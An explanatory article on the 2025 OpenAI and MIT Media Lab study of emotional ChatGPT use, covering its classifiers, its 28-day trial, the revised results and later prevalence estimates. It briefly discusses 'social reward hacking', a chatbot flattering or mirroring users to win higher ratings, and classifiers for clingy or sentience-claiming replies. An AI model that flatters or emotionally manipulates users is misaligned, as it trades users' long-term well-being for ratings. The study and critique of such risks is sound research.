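# The 2025 OpenAI and MIT Media Lab study of emotional ChatGPT use

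## What was the study, and what did it set out to measure?

People mostly use ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, for questions and tasks, but some also turn to it for comfort or company. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a two-part study of this emotional use and how it relates to loneliness, contact with other people and dependence on the chatbot. In one part, OpenAI researchers examined how people were already using ChatGPT. The other part was a 28-day experiment that 981 people completed.

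OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab announced the study jointly in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), dated 21 March, and the Media Lab posted the same text. Two papers came with the announcement. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole project, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full. Both papers have the same eleven authors, four from OpenAI and seven from the Media Lab. Neither had gone through peer review. In October 2025 Fang and colleagues revised their paper and retitled it *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, and its main result changed.

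### Why the researchers looked at emotional use

ChatGPT's conversational style lets people use it to replace human relationships, although OpenAI did not design it for that, according to the announcement. By early 2025 it had more than 400 million users a week, so even an uncommon use could involve a lot of people.

OpenAI had recently released Advanced Voice Mode, in which a single model processes the user's speech and replies aloud in real time. The older voice feature used separate software to transcribe the user's speech, generate a text reply and read it aloud. Phang and colleagues thought the new mode's more lifelike speech might raise the risk of emotional attachment. They expected it to lead to more emotional use than typing and to have a greater effect on well-being.

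The researchers framed their concern using two ideas from AI safety research. *Socioaffective alignment*, a term from Hannah Rose Kirk and her co-authors, means that an AI system should suit its user's changing social and psychological life as well as complete tasks correctly. *Social reward hacking* happens when a system earns higher ratings by exploiting social cues, for example by flattering or mirroring its users. A chatbot that is good at this might comfort people in the moment but leave them worse off in the long run.

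Phang and colleagues admit that the line between help and manipulation is blurry. A chatbot that urges a discouraged student to keep practising a language is influencing what the student wants, but in service of a goal the student chose. A transcript may not be enough to tell whether such encouragement is help or manipulation, and harm that builds up over many conversations may not be visible in any one of them. The researchers therefore needed evidence about people's lives outside the chat as well as the chat itself.

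### Observation and experiment

The platform study examined real ChatGPT use by combining automated classification of conversations with a survey of users. It covered a great many users, and nobody told them what to talk about or for how long, so it is the better guide to how people behave without instructions.

Analyzing users' conversations reveals little about what caused changes in them. If a user's conversations grew steadily more affectionate, the cause might be the chatbot's manner or something in the user's life, and OpenAI had too little information to tell which. The company did not collect many facts that a researcher would want to account for, such as gender or earlier experience with AI. To protect privacy, no human read the conversations, and the software kept only its yes-or-no labels. OpenAI also could not give some users a warmer chatbot without asking them, because its researchers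 held that people should first agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being.

In the trial, the researchers gave each participant a specially created ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to type, to use a warm and expressive ChatGPT voice, or to use a formal and distant one. They also randomly assigned them personal topics, practical topics, or no set topic. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a clear difference at the end is probably an effect of the assignment. Participants had also consented to close analysis of their conversations and answered questions about themselves.

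The trial sacrificed scale and naturalness. Some participants had to discuss subjects that did not interest them, in a voice they might not have chosen. Phang and colleagues suspect this reduced emotional use, since most such use is presumably voluntary.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but cannot compare using ChatGPT with not using it. The researchers did not assign the amount of use either. After their five minutes, participants could keep talking for as long as they liked, so the trial's evidence on heavy use is observational, like the platform study's, although the trial has much better information about its participants. The two research questions that the team registered publicly before the trial were about voice and type of conversation, not time spent.

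OpenAI's researchers built the classifiers and analysed the platform data, while the Media Lab's researchers advised on the survey questions. Both groups designed and ran the trial and analysed its results, after obtaining joint approval from an ethics board, although the announcement credits the trial to the Media Lab team alone. OpenAI was therefore involved in every part of a study of its own product. It had the most control over the platform data, where the published list of contributions shows no Media Lab role in the analysis.

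### What the researchers measured

*Affective use* is the study's term for using a chatbot for emotional reasons, such as seeking comfort, managing a mood or expressing feelings. An *affective cue* is a sign in a particular exchange that emotion is shaping it, such as affection, a plea for support or a pet name. Affective use depends on the user's motive, but software that reads transcripts can only find cues. It could miss the affective use of a man who chats about football every evening because his flat is too quiet, since he may leave no cue. "Thank you for being here" at the end of a tax question would count as a cue whatever the user's motive.

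Phang and colleagues acknowledge that emotional well-being is too broad for one study to cover. They narrowed it to four outcomes and measured each with a questionnaire from earlier research.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Range | A higher score means | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | ULS-8, a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | 1 to 4 | Feeling more alone | Before the trial |
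| Socialization | LSNS-6, a version of the Lubben Social Network Scale | 0 to 5 | More contact with family and friends | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence | ADS-9, from the Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | More need for the chatbot, more distress without it | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use | PCUS, the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | More signs of addiction-like use | End of week 1 |

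Each score is the average of a participant's answers to the questions on that scale. Higher scores are worse on every scale except socialization, where lower scores are worse.

The trial measured loneliness, which is a feeling, separately from socialization, which is an amount of contact. People can be content with few friends or feel isolated despite seeing people often. If ChatGPT eased loneliness while taking up time people used to spend with friends, a loneliness questionnaire alone would show only the improvement. On average, participants ended the trial less lonely than they began it, but they also socialized less.

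The dependence scale comes from research on relationships between people, where its criteria include an intense longing for one's partner. Fang and colleagues adapted its items on craving to refer to the chatbot. The problematic-use scale is newer and was designed for ChatGPT. It covers preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and use of the chatbot to change one's mood. The baseline for both scales is the end of the first week, so any dependence that developed in the first few days does not count as a change.

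Only the trial used these four questionnaires. The platform survey had 11 questions, mainly to find out whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or as a companion. Users said, for example, whether they considered it a friend, whether they would be upset to lose access to it for a while, and whether using it had changed their desire to interact with other people. The survey had no question about whether users were lonely. One of the classifiers is called "loneliness", but it flags language in a conversation that suggests isolation and doesn't measure how users say they feel.

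In the main paper's summary, Phang and colleagues write that very high usage was associated in both parts with "increased self-reported indicators of dependence". Those indicators are scores on an established scale in the trial, but answers to single questions in the platform study, such as the one about losing access. The two results agree in direction but are not measurements of the same thing, and any figure for loneliness can only come from the trial.

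### How many conversations, and whose

The announcement describes an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions", which is easily mistaken for 40 million chats. Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT* gave the figure as "over 40 million", while Gulf News' *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* gave it as 3 million conversations.

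The figures of 36 million and 40 million almost certainly describe the same work. Phang and colleagues ran roughly 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations, about twelve per conversation, and nothing else they counted comes close to 40 million. Each classification is a language model's answer to one question about a conversation, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support. The study's question set, EmoClassifiersV1, has 25 questions, but the software skips many of them when a conversation shows no sign of emotion.

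In the PDF on OpenAI's website, Phang and colleagues give "over 4 million conversations" in the abstract but over 3 million in the body. The other public version of the paper has 3 million in both places, so that is the safer number. The trial produced only 31,857 conversations, containing more than 300,000 messages.

The 3 million conversations all took place in Advanced Voice Mode and came from two groups, so they are not a cross-section of ChatGPT use. *Power users* ranked among the 1,000 heaviest senders of Advanced Voice Mode messages on at least one day of the study. *Control users* were a random sample of everyone who used the feature. People who only typed to ChatGPT appear in a smaller preliminary comparison of text and voice, but not in the main analysis.

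For the trial, Fang and colleagues recruited 2,539 adults in the United States who were fluent in English, through a company that supplies paid research participants, and offered them $100 for finishing. Of these, 981 completed the study, and nearly 70% of those who did had never used ChatGPT's voice features before. The platform study, by contrast, covered people who had chosen to use voice, some of them very heavily. Differences between the two sets of results could therefore come from the participants as easily as from the method.

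Both parts of the study excluded anyone who reported being under 18 and covered only English conversations on ChatGPT. OpenAI and the Media Lab also describe the participants as American. That is clear for the trial, but it may be too narrow for the platform data, which Phang and colleagues describe filtering by language but don't mention filtering by country.

The platform study began in the last quarter of 2024, followed heavy users over three months, and drew 4,076 survey responses in mid-November. Neither paper gives calendar dates for the trial, though Fang and colleagues mention that holidays may have affected the results. CloudResearch, the recruitment company, places the project "early in 2025" in *OpenAI's 28-Day Study on Connect*. The researchers must have finished collecting data before the announcement on 21 March, so if the trial started in late January or February, they had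 a few weeks at most to analyse the data.

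## How were the conversations analysed, and how concentrated was emotional use?

EmoClassifiersV1, the study's set of 25 questions for a language model, works in two stages. Phang and colleagues based the questions on earlier research and on material such as the red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which testers looked for the model's failings.

### How the classifiers work

After the software excludes anything not in English, five broad classifiers assess each conversation as a whole. They cover loneliness, vulnerability (openness about struggles or sensitive feelings), problematic use (signs of compulsive or unhealthy use), self-esteem (self-doubt or remarks about one's worth) and dependence (reliance on ChatGPT for emotional support).

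The second stage uses twenty narrower classifiers. Twelve cover the user's messages, with names such as "Seeking Support", "Sharing Problems" and "Prefer Chatbot". Six cover ChatGPT's replies, including whether it makes clingy demands or claims to be sentient. Two cover a user's message together with the reply, for instance to detect a relationship title such as "girlfriend". The researchers linked each narrow classifier to at least one broad one. The software runs the narrow classifier only if at least one of its broad classifiers returns a "yes", and otherwise records a "no". This saves computation, but when the broad classifiers wrongly return a "no", the narrow ones that depend on them never run and can miss relevant conversations.

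The "Pet Name" question is "Does the assistant's message involve the use of a pet name", with "honey", "sweetie" and "baby" as examples. The model can answer yes, no or unsure. Under the standard instructions around the question, the model should disregard the content of any story or image the user wants help with, and may answer "no" when a message is too short to judge. In the sample Phang and colleagues print, a user calls ChatGPT their best friend and ChatGPT replies "Neat!" The correct answer for Pet Name is no, since the question applies only to the reply.

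Some of the other questions have looser criteria. "Affectionate Language" covers appreciation as well as affection, and "Personal Questions" covers any reply with a "significant degree of interest in the user", which a friendly chatbot might show to almost anyone. The apparent rate of emotional use therefore depends heavily on the classifier.

For the platform study, the researchers queried the model once per classifier for each conversation. For the trial, they queried it about individual messages or exchanges, and one positive result was enough to flag the whole conversation. They then calculated each user's activation rate, the share of that user's conversations that a given classifier flagged.

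The software attached its labels to an internal user identifier, which let the researchers follow power users over time and compare their labels with their survey answers. The researchers did not use the identifier to link any other information, and they analysed control users' survey answers only in aggregate. No person read the conversations, so the researchers could not check whether "baby" in a flagged conversation was a term of endearment or referred to an infant.

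The team later wrote a larger set, EmoClassifiersV2, with 53 classifiers and alternative wordings for some of the questions. Because it has more classifiers and no first-stage filter, they ran it only on the trial's conversations. OpenAI published the prompts for both sets.

### Voice and text

Before the main analysis, the researchers ran EmoClassifiersV1 on a separate set of 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, with personal details removed. The set included text chats and conversations in both Advanced Voice Mode and the older Standard Voice Mode. Most classifiers activated between 3 and 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text.

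The older voice feature set off the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode, despite its less lifelike speech. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have got used to the new mode. Another possibility is that people who want company would rather talk than type, whichever voice feature they have. The trial could test this because it assigned people to voice or text at random.

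Conversation length might also explain some of the gap. People may put several questions into one typed message but ask them one at a time when speaking, so voice conversations could contain more messages. If the researchers scored each message separately in this run, the extra messages gave voice conversations more chances to trigger a classifier. They do not say which scoring method they used.

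### Power users and control users

For the main study, OpenAI added new power users to the group every day. They stayed in the group once added, and the software classified all their Advanced Voice Mode conversations from then on. The researchers assumed that emotional use goes together with heavy use, so they looked for it among heavy users.

A pop-up on the ChatGPT website invited both groups to take the survey, which received 2,333 responses from control users and 1,743 from power users. The table uses the breakdown in Phang and colleagues to show the share who agreed or strongly agreed with some of the statements.

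| Statement | Power users | Control users |
|---|---|---|
| I consider ChatGPT a friend | 42% | 32% |
| I would be upset if its voice changed significantly | 36% | 26% |
| I would be upset if its "personality" changed significantly | 38% | 32% |
| Talking to it is more comfortable than talking face to face | 41% | 37% |
| It has supported me in difficult situations | 45% | 41% |
| I would be upset to lose access for a while | 65% | 62% |
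| I can rely on it for useful or knowledge-seeking tasks | 82% | 84% |

The researchers call the differences small, and most are. The gap on the item about losing access, which is the closest to dependence, is only three points. The platform study therefore modestly supports the paper's claim that very high use is associated with signs of dependence.

In the control group of ordinary voice users, about a third of those who replied considered ChatGPT a friend, which is more surprising than the gaps between the groups. But the survey was voluntary, and people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more willing to answer. It also appeared only on the website, so it missed people who used ChatGPT only on their phones, even though Advanced Voice Mode had started on mobile devices.

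### A small group among the heavy users

Power users tended to trigger every classifier more often than control users. For some classifiers, including Pet Name and Demands, the rate was more than double. Both of those cues still appeared in a few percent of conversations at most.

To see how emotional use varied among power users, Phang and colleagues looked at the about 6,000 who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, they ranked these users by activation rate. On most classifiers, most users had rates close to zero, often below 1%. Rates became substantial only in the top tenth, where a small number of users triggered the classifier in more than half of their conversations. These results are the basis for the study's main platform finding that a small number of users account for a disproportionate share of affective use.

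Each classifier has its own ranking of users, so the top users for Pet Name may differ from those for Seeking Support, and the rankings do not identify a single group of 600 emotionally attached users. One affectionate remark can activate a classifier for a long conversation about something else, so someone with an activation rate above 50% may have spent less than half their time with ChatGPT on emotional matters.

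ChatGPT's Custom Instructions feature, which lets users tell it how to respond, for example by being affectionate, does not seem to explain why some users had the highest activation rates. The spread of rates was much the same among users with and without such instructions.

The researchers could compare survey answers with ChatGPT use for about 400 power users who had answered the survey and chatted mostly in English. The average activation rate for Pet Name was 0.8% among those who strongly disagreed that ChatGPT was a friend and 11.2% among those who strongly agreed, according to Phang and colleagues. For Seeking Support, the rates were 10.8% and 21.4%. The comparison cannot show whether affectionate replies led some users to think of ChatGPT as a friend or whether users who already did drew out those replies.

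The survey also asked the same users whether ChatGPT had changed their desire to interact with other people. Those who said it had increased that desire sought support in 20.7% of their conversations, compared with 8.5% for those who said it had decreased it. With so few respondents, this difference is only suggestive, but it does not fit the idea that people who turn to ChatGPT for comfort generally lose interest in other people.

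Some classifiers often flagged conversations even among users who did not see ChatGPT as a friend. The broad loneliness classifier flagged 57% of conversations among people who strongly disagreed that ChatGPT was a friend, and about 73% among those who agreed. It may be useful as a first-stage filter, but it is a poor way to count lonely people. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that affective cues were absent from the "vast majority" of conversations, which is true of pet names but less clearly true of the broader categories.

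The announcement also describes emotional engagement as "rare in real-world usage". The concentration finding cannot establish this, because the researchers measured concentration among users selected for heavy voice use, not ChatGPT users in general. The other comparisons do suggest that emotional engagement is less common overall than among power users, since control users triggered the classifiers less often and text conversations triggered them even less often.

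### Changes over three months

For each power user, the researchers calculated the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier, then fitted a straight line to see whether that share rose or fell over time. They included only users with at least 14 days of activity, roughly half the group. Most lines were flat or falling, while a minority of users showed a rise.

People were enrolled in the group after a burst of heavy use, which could by itself produce falling trends. Suppose someone going through a breakup talks to ChatGPT for hours, enters the group on their busiest day and is back to normal two weeks later. Their emotional use would fall over the period whatever effect ChatGPT had on them, and any build-up before that day would be missing from the data. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that enrolling people this way may have biased what they observed. The flat and falling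 trends are therefore weak evidence that heavy use does not deepen attachment.

The rise among a minority of users is also uncertain. On a day with only one conversation, a user's score is either 0% or 100%, so a few such days near the start or end can change the slope of that user's trend line. With thousands of users, some lines would rise by chance.

### Could classifier errors explain the pattern?

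The researchers checked each classifier against a small set of internal examples, but the paper gives no error rates. They acknowledge that the classifiers sometimes make mistakes and present the labels as descriptive statistics about users rather than precise readings of single conversations. They also point out that the labels agree with the survey answers.

That agreement is good evidence that the classifiers detect something real, but weaker evidence that the percentages are right. A classifier that flagged conversations twice as often as it should for everyone would still give higher scores to people who call ChatGPT a friend.

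Errors matter most when a cue is rare, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows how false alarms from a language model can then inflate its measured frequency. Suppose 1% of conversations contain a pet name, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 0.9% of all conversations correctly and 1.98% by mistake, for a total of 2.88%, nearly three times the true figure.

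*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains a standard correction, which requires known error rates. In this example, the correction is to subtract the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divide by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate: (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) = 1%. Without error rates for EmoClassifiersV1, outside researchers cannot correct the platform figures this way.

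The finding that emotional use was concentrated among a small number of users is less vulnerable to classifier error than the averages are. False alarms spread evenly across users would raise everyone's score, but most users scored close to zero on most classifiers, so false alarms among them must have been rare. Errors could still cluster in particular people. For example, someone who practises a language through role play might trigger the classifiers repeatedly.

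Long conversations cause a different problem when the model judges messages one at a time, as it did in the trial. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages and the mistakes are independent, a conversation with 50 messages has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^50). Heavier users in the trial tended to have longer conversations, so false alarms could make these users look more emotional than they were.

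To check, Phang and colleagues devised an adjusted score. Suppose the model has judged N messages in a conversation and flagged m of them, and that a standard conversation has K messages. A conversation shorter than K still scores 1 if it has any flagged message and 0 if it has none. For longer conversations, the formula is:

Adjusted score = 1 − C(N−m, K) / C(N, K)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The score is therefore the chance that K messages picked at random would include at least one flagged message. If a conversation has 20 messages, one of them flagged, and K is 5, the score is 1 − 11,628/15,504, or 0.25 instead of 1. With four flagged messages, it would be 0.72.

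When the researchers applied this score to the trial, the pattern across lighter and heavier users stayed similar, although the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others. A single sincere "I love you" among 20 messages would also score 0.25, so the adjustment cannot distinguish a mistake from a real cue. The paper's main results use the unadjusted scores.

In the platform study, the model judged each conversation in one query, so the 39% figure does not apply. Length could still affect the results, because a longer transcript contains more text to misread and more opportunities for a genuine cue. The paper does not report how accuracy varied with length, so some users in the top tenth may be there partly because they had very long conversations.

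## Did heavier use make people lonelier or more dependent?

In the trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month slightly lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot than people who spent less. It is unclear whether the extra time caused this, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers did assign the chatbot's manner and the kind of conversation. They reported several effects of these assignments in March 2025, but none in October 2025.

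### How the trial worked

Fang and colleagues combined three modes of ChatGPT (text, engaging voice and neutral voice) with three kinds of daily task (personal, non-personal and open-ended) to make nine groups. The text groups had no access to Advanced Voice Mode, while the voice groups used it with extra instructions that set its personality. The engaging voice's instructions, which Phang and colleagues print in full, began by describing it as "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and required it to reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice's instructions described it as "formal, composed, and efficient" and required it to keep an even tone whatever the user's mood.

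People with the personal task received a daily conversation prompt on a subject such as their most treasured memory. A typical non-personal prompt was a request for help with saving money and budgeting.

Participants reported their mood after each day's session and filled in longer questionnaires every week and at the end. To count as finishing, they had to complete all the main questionnaires, not miss the daily one for more than three days in a row, and hold at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 did so. The nine groups averaged 109 people each, and the smallest had 99.

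The researchers could not stop people assigned to the voice groups from typing, so someone who held ten spoken conversations and typed for the rest of the month still counted as a voice participant. That would have made the groups more alike and any effect of voice harder to detect.

### The March and October results

In version 1 of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that, among people with the same amount of use, those assigned to either voice mode finished less lonely, less dependent and with less problematic use than those assigned to text. This advantage shrank as use increased, especially with the neutral voice. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than people who used text as much.

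People given personal prompts were lonelier at the end of the study than those who chose their own topics, but they were less dependent on ChatGPT and showed less problematic use. These differences faded among heavier users. Non-personal conversations were associated with greater dependence only among heavy users.

Fang and colleagues posted version 2 of their paper on 2 October 2025. In the abstract, they report that the assigned conditions had no significant effects on any of the four outcomes, although the conversations differed between groups. Their main result is now that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

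The new abstract does not explain why the result changed, but there were already reasons to doubt the earlier one. Version 1 included a mixed model, a type of regression that can allow for several measurements from the same person, and it showed no significant effects of the conditions. The significant effects came from an ordinary regression whose table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom. Residual degrees of freedom are roughly the number of data points minus the number of quantities estimated, so the figure should be below 981. Either the table contains an error or each participant supplied about five rows of data. In the latter case, treating the rows as independent would make the results look more certain than they were. It is unknown whether this had anything to do with the revision.

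Version 1's comparison of people "at equal usage" had another weakness, because usage came after random assignment and may have depended on it. Phang and colleagues found that the engaging voice with no set task was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users, which suggests that a lively voice and a free choice of topic may have encouraged people to talk longer. Someone who talked for ten minutes a day to a deliberately distant voice may therefore have wanted company more than someone who talked for as long to an engaging one. Matching them on time gives up some of the protection that randomization provides against such differences.

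The time estimates could also have favoured voice. Typed chats have no recordings to measure, so the researchers estimated time from the gaps between messages in every mode. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the whole gap as use, and otherwise they counted 15 seconds. A participant who spent three minutes composing a long question would have only 15 seconds counted. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this could undercount typing in particular. If it did, text users spent longer with ChatGPT than voice users with the same recorded time. Since heavier users generally did worse, this would make text look worse than it was.

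The platform paper and the joint announcement both rely on version 1 of the trial paper. In the announcement, OpenAI says voice was associated with better well-being "when used briefly" and worse outcomes with prolonged daily use. The trial's researchers no longer report that result.

Version 2 does not rule out an effect of the chatbot's manner, however. With about 327 people in each mode, a simple comparison of two modes has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). Adjusting for starting scores would raise that chance somewhat. The trial could still miss a smaller effect, or a large one confined to a few vulnerable people.

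### How strong was the link with time spent?

Both versions report a link between heavier use and worse outcomes. The table gives the coefficients from version 1, where a positive number means heavier users finished with a higher score. It also shows what Phang and colleagues found when they divided participants by total time into ten equal groups of about 98 people.

| Outcome | Coefficient for usage (version 1) | Change among the heaviest users |
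|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.03 | No significant change reported |
| Socialization | −0.05 | Significant fall |
| Emotional dependence | 0.10 | Significant rise |
| Problematic use | 0.04 | Significant rise |

The evidence is weakest for loneliness, which many of the headlines mentioned. Heavier users were lonelier in version 1's regression, but Phang and colleagues do not list loneliness among the outcomes that worsened significantly in the top groups. Dependence has the largest coefficient.

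Phang and colleagues also report a correlation of r = −0.217 between time spent with ChatGPT and change in socialization. The link is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but differences in use account for only about 5% of the variation in how much people's socialization changed (0.217² ≈ 0.047). Knowing how long a participant spent with ChatGPT would therefore be little help in predicting whether that person socialized more or less.

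"Heavy" use in the trial was also modest. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes. Even if these figures are somewhat low, participants were mostly doing a paid task. Extending the trial's trend line to someone who talks to ChatGPT for several hours every evening would be guesswork.

Heavier users triggered the emotional classifiers more often, and among participants who could choose their own topics, casual conversation and small talk made up a larger share of use as total time increased. Phang and colleagues write that total time predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor they found. The people who went well beyond their five minutes therefore seem to have done so partly for company, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the time from the reasons for spending it.

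### Did the extra use cause the harm?

Causation may run the other way, with people turning to the chatbot because they are lonely or have little company. The trial found some evidence for this. Participants who socialized less at the start went on to use ChatGPT more, although the correlation was tiny (r = −0.09, explaining less than 1% of the variation). Those who were lonelier at the start also showed more affective cues in their conversations.

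Starting differences probably do not explain the whole link. In version 1's regression, longer use predicted lower socialization at the end even after adjusting for socialization at the start. But this adjustment only accounts for what the first questionnaire measured. Suppose a participant's closest friend moves away in the second week, and the participant then sees fewer people and spends her evenings chatting with ChatGPT. The data would show a heavy user whose socialization fell, whether the chatbot made things worse for her, made them better or had no effect.

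Causation could also run both ways. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026) describes research in which isolation predicted later social use of chatbots, and such use predicted later isolation.

Regression to the mean also makes the results harder to interpret. People who give an unusually low score on one questionnaire tend to score closer to average on the next, partly because a bad week or a careless answer doesn't recur. Phang and colleagues saw this pattern in all four outcomes. Socialization, for example, tended to rise among participants who began low and fall among those who began high (r = −0.069).

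Regression to the mean cannot easily explain the link between heavier use and lower socialization. Heavier users began with slightly lower scores, so regression would probably have nudged them upward, yet their scores fell. It may even have hidden a little of the link. This is a reason to take the link seriously, but an outside event, such as a friend moving away, could still have both reduced someone's socializing and increased their use.

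The results for dependence and problematic use are hard to interpret for a different reason. Someone who scores highly on the problematic-use scale will almost by definition use ChatGPT a lot, so a correlation between the two was likely whether time with the chatbot produces compulsive habits or people with compulsive habits spend more time with it.

The late baseline for these two scales could also have led the trial to underestimate how much dependence developed. If people became attached to ChatGPT within the first week, adjusting for their first score would remove part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

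About 61% of recruits did not finish, which could bias the results in either direction. People who found the chatbot dull may have quit, leaving a group that liked it more than most. People who felt worse may also have quit, so the data may miss some of the harm. The nine groups ended up similar in size, which is mildly reassuring about the comparisons between them, but they could still have lost different sorts of people.

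All four outcomes were self-reported, so a participant who had started to worry about how much time she spent with ChatGPT might describe her social life more negatively even if she saw as many people as before. Phang and colleagues also caution that 28 days may be too short to detect meaningful changes in well-being.

### Were people better or worse off overall?

Loneliness and socialization both fell on average during the trial, but this does not show that ChatGPT soothed people while drawing them away from their friends. The trial had no chatbot-free group, so it cannot rule out that both would have fallen anyway. If it began soon after the winter holidays, many participants would have seen less of their families as the weeks passed, with or without ChatGPT. Loneliness can also change with the season.

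The trial by Phang and colleagues had no comparison group, which they list among the things they would change if they ran it again. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include one, and found no simple overall effect on loneliness or social health.

Participants became less lonely on average, but heavier users finished the study lonelier than lighter users. Both can be true if heavier users improved less. A headline saying that ChatGPT made participants lonelier would therefore be wrong about the average participant, regardless of what caused the change.

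### Which people did worse?

The researchers also looked at whether some kinds of people had worse outcomes. In version 1, participants with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier at the end of the study, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. In the version 2 abstract, Fang and colleagues link both trust and social attraction (roughly, seeing the chatbot as a potential friend) to higher dependence and more problematic use.

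These links fit the platform study, where users who called ChatGPT a friend also had more emotional conversations with it. They might help identify people at risk, but they don't show that trust leads to dependence. Dependence could also lead to trust, since someone who relies on a chatbot every night has good reason to describe it as trustworthy and friendly. Seeing the chatbot as a friend may be part of becoming dependent on it, or an early sign of dependence, as much as a fixed trait the person had before the first conversation.

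The attachment result is less open to this objection, since a tendency to become attached to other people presumably existed before the trial. However, the researchers did not randomly assign any of these traits. They described this part of the analysis as exploratory and had not registered questions about personality in advance. Testing many traits against four outcomes will also produce a few links that look significant by chance.

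### Why did voice look more emotional on the platform?

On the platform, affective cues were several times as common in voice conversations as in text. But when Phang and colleagues assigned people to a mode in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more affective cues, and on some measures the cues were more common in text. The classifiers detected them more often in ChatGPT's typed replies than in its replies in either voice mode, including the engaging one.

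Phang and colleagues suggest that people looking for emotional contact choose voice. On the platform, a user may open voice mode to talk through a bad day but type to get a spreadsheet formula. If so, differences between the two modes mostly reflect who is using them or what mood they are in. In the trial, researchers randomly assigned people to type or speak and gave both groups the same kinds of prompt, and a typed conversation about a treasured memory can be just as emotional as a spoken one.

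ChatGPT expressed more emotion with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, but users did not clearly express more emotion in return. This is some evidence that a warmer voice does not by itself draw people into an emotional relationship, at least within a month.

Self-selection is the best available explanation for the gap, but the trial was not an ideal test of it. Most participants were new to ChatGPT's voice features, and many may have felt awkward confiding aloud in a voice they had not picked. Voice may also change what people talk about. Among participants who chose their own topics, those randomly assigned the engaging voice were more likely to make small talk.

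## What have later studies added?

### Is emotional use rare?

OpenAI said in its March 2025 announcement that emotional engagement with ChatGPT was rare, although the main analysis covered only voice users. Later estimates for other groups range from 0.03% to almost 70%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

Two of the estimates come from sorting everyday chats by subject. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues did this for ChatGPT in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites their paper as evidence that social use is uncommon. Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic looked for "affective" conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, and *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports their result.

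OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers a narrower topic, emotional reliance, one sign of which is exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a user's relationships or obligations. An internal OpenAI document counts a much broader category, requests for life advice. The New York Times reported on the document in November 2026, according to Faisal's *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (2026). The table also includes *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of participants' ChatGPT conversations, and a survey that Gawel describes in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026).

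| Share | Of what | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | ChatGPT messages | Possible heightened attachment | OpenAI |
| 0.15% | ChatGPT users in a given week | Possible heightened attachment | OpenAI |
| 1.9% | ChatGPT messages | Relationships or personal reflection | Chatterji and colleagues |
| 2.9% | Claude conversations | Emotional support, advice, companionship | McCain and colleagues |
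| About 15% | ChatGPT conversations | Life advice, nearly half of it on relationships and other interpersonal problems | Faisal |
| Nearly a third | Adult users of generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental-health help | Gawel |
| Almost 70% | Study participants, mid-2025 | At least one exchange with ChatGPT as a companion | *Bowling with ChatGPT* |

The same behaviour can make up very different shares of messages, conversations and users. Suppose 1,000 people each send 100 messages a week, in ten conversations of ten messages. If 100 of them each mention feeling lonely in one message, that is 10% of users, 1% of conversations and 0.1% of messages. If one person instead sends all 100 messages about loneliness, the share of messages is still 0.1%, but the share of users falls to 0.1%. The message share alone therefore cannot confirm or refute the 2025 finding that a few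 people account for much of the emotional use.

Definitions matter at least as much. If nearly half of the life-advice conversations concern interpersonal problems, those make up about 7% of all conversations, well above the 1.9% of messages that Chatterji and colleagues found. Counting conversations instead of messages probably doesn't explain the gap. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that conversations about relationships and personal reflection tend to run longer than tasks such as translation. They should therefore make up a larger share of messages than of conversations. Growth since 2025 and a broader definition are more likely explanations. Chatterji and colleagues gave each message only one topic, so a request to reword a text to an estranged sister could count as writing.

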